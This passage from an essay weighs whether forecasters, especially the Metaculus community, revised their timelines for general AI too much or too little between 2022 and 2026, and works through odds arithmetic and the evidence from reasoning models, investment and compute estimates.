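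The Metaculus community kept updating toward general AI arriving sooner after its median date fell sharply in 2022 and 2023, though the date itself then barely changed. In spring 2023 the community gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by October 2031. If the yearly chance was constant, more than three years without general AI should have lowered that probability to about 35%. Judging by the quartiles that Metaculus published, it was about 55% by the second half of 2026. The odds were therefore about 2.3 times what they would have been if only time had passed.

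Whether that makes the earlier fall too small depends on how much of the later evidence was new. The success of training models to reason was partly new. Earlier results with step-by-step answers had pointed towards it, but few people could have known how far it would go. If a forecaster in 2023 had given such training a 40% chance of working this well by 2025, most of their later rise would be a response to news they couldn't have included earlier.

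Investment was also partly new information. In December 2022 Barnett was still unsure that training budgets would reach $10 billion to $100 billion within ten years, and he was paying more attention to this than most. Wiblin attributes the shorter forecasts of 2026 partly to an explosion in AI companies' revenue, a jump in capabilities and METR's measurements of the tasks AI can complete. Even a forecaster who had expected some revenue growth could reasonably have been surprised by this much.

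People who think the revisions went too far can cite the surveys of AI researchers. When respondents' dates do not move with the research, then move after the publicity, and do not fit their own views on particular tasks, vividness probably explains much of the change.

This is good evidence about what triggered the change, but much weaker evidence that the new date was too early. The old date didn't reflect years of published results, so a researcher could have reacted to the publicity and still ended up closer to what the evidence supported. If excitement had made forecasts too early, they should also have moved later as it faded. Most of the fall in the Metaculus date came before ChatGPT, and the date stayed almost unchanged for at least a year and a half after spring 2023. Forecasts did move later in 2025, but for specific reasons.

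The case that the revisions were too small is strongest where forecasters had better numbers available but didn't use them. Published measurements of the rate of algorithmic progress were higher than the rates in the best-known compute models, and using them at the start of 2023 would have moved the forecast date years earlier. Forecasters could have made that correction without foreseeing reasoning models. The incentive to update slowly that Cotra described may partly explain why some didn't.

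A forecaster who doubted the compute models needed to update less. Suppose faster growth raised a model's probability of AGI by 2035 from 20% to 50%, quadrupling the odds. Someone who gave the model a 50% chance of being right, as Ege Erdil roughly did, and otherwise put AGI by 2035 at 10%, should have gone from 15% to 30%. That multiplies the odds by 2.4, which is not far from the change many forecasters made.
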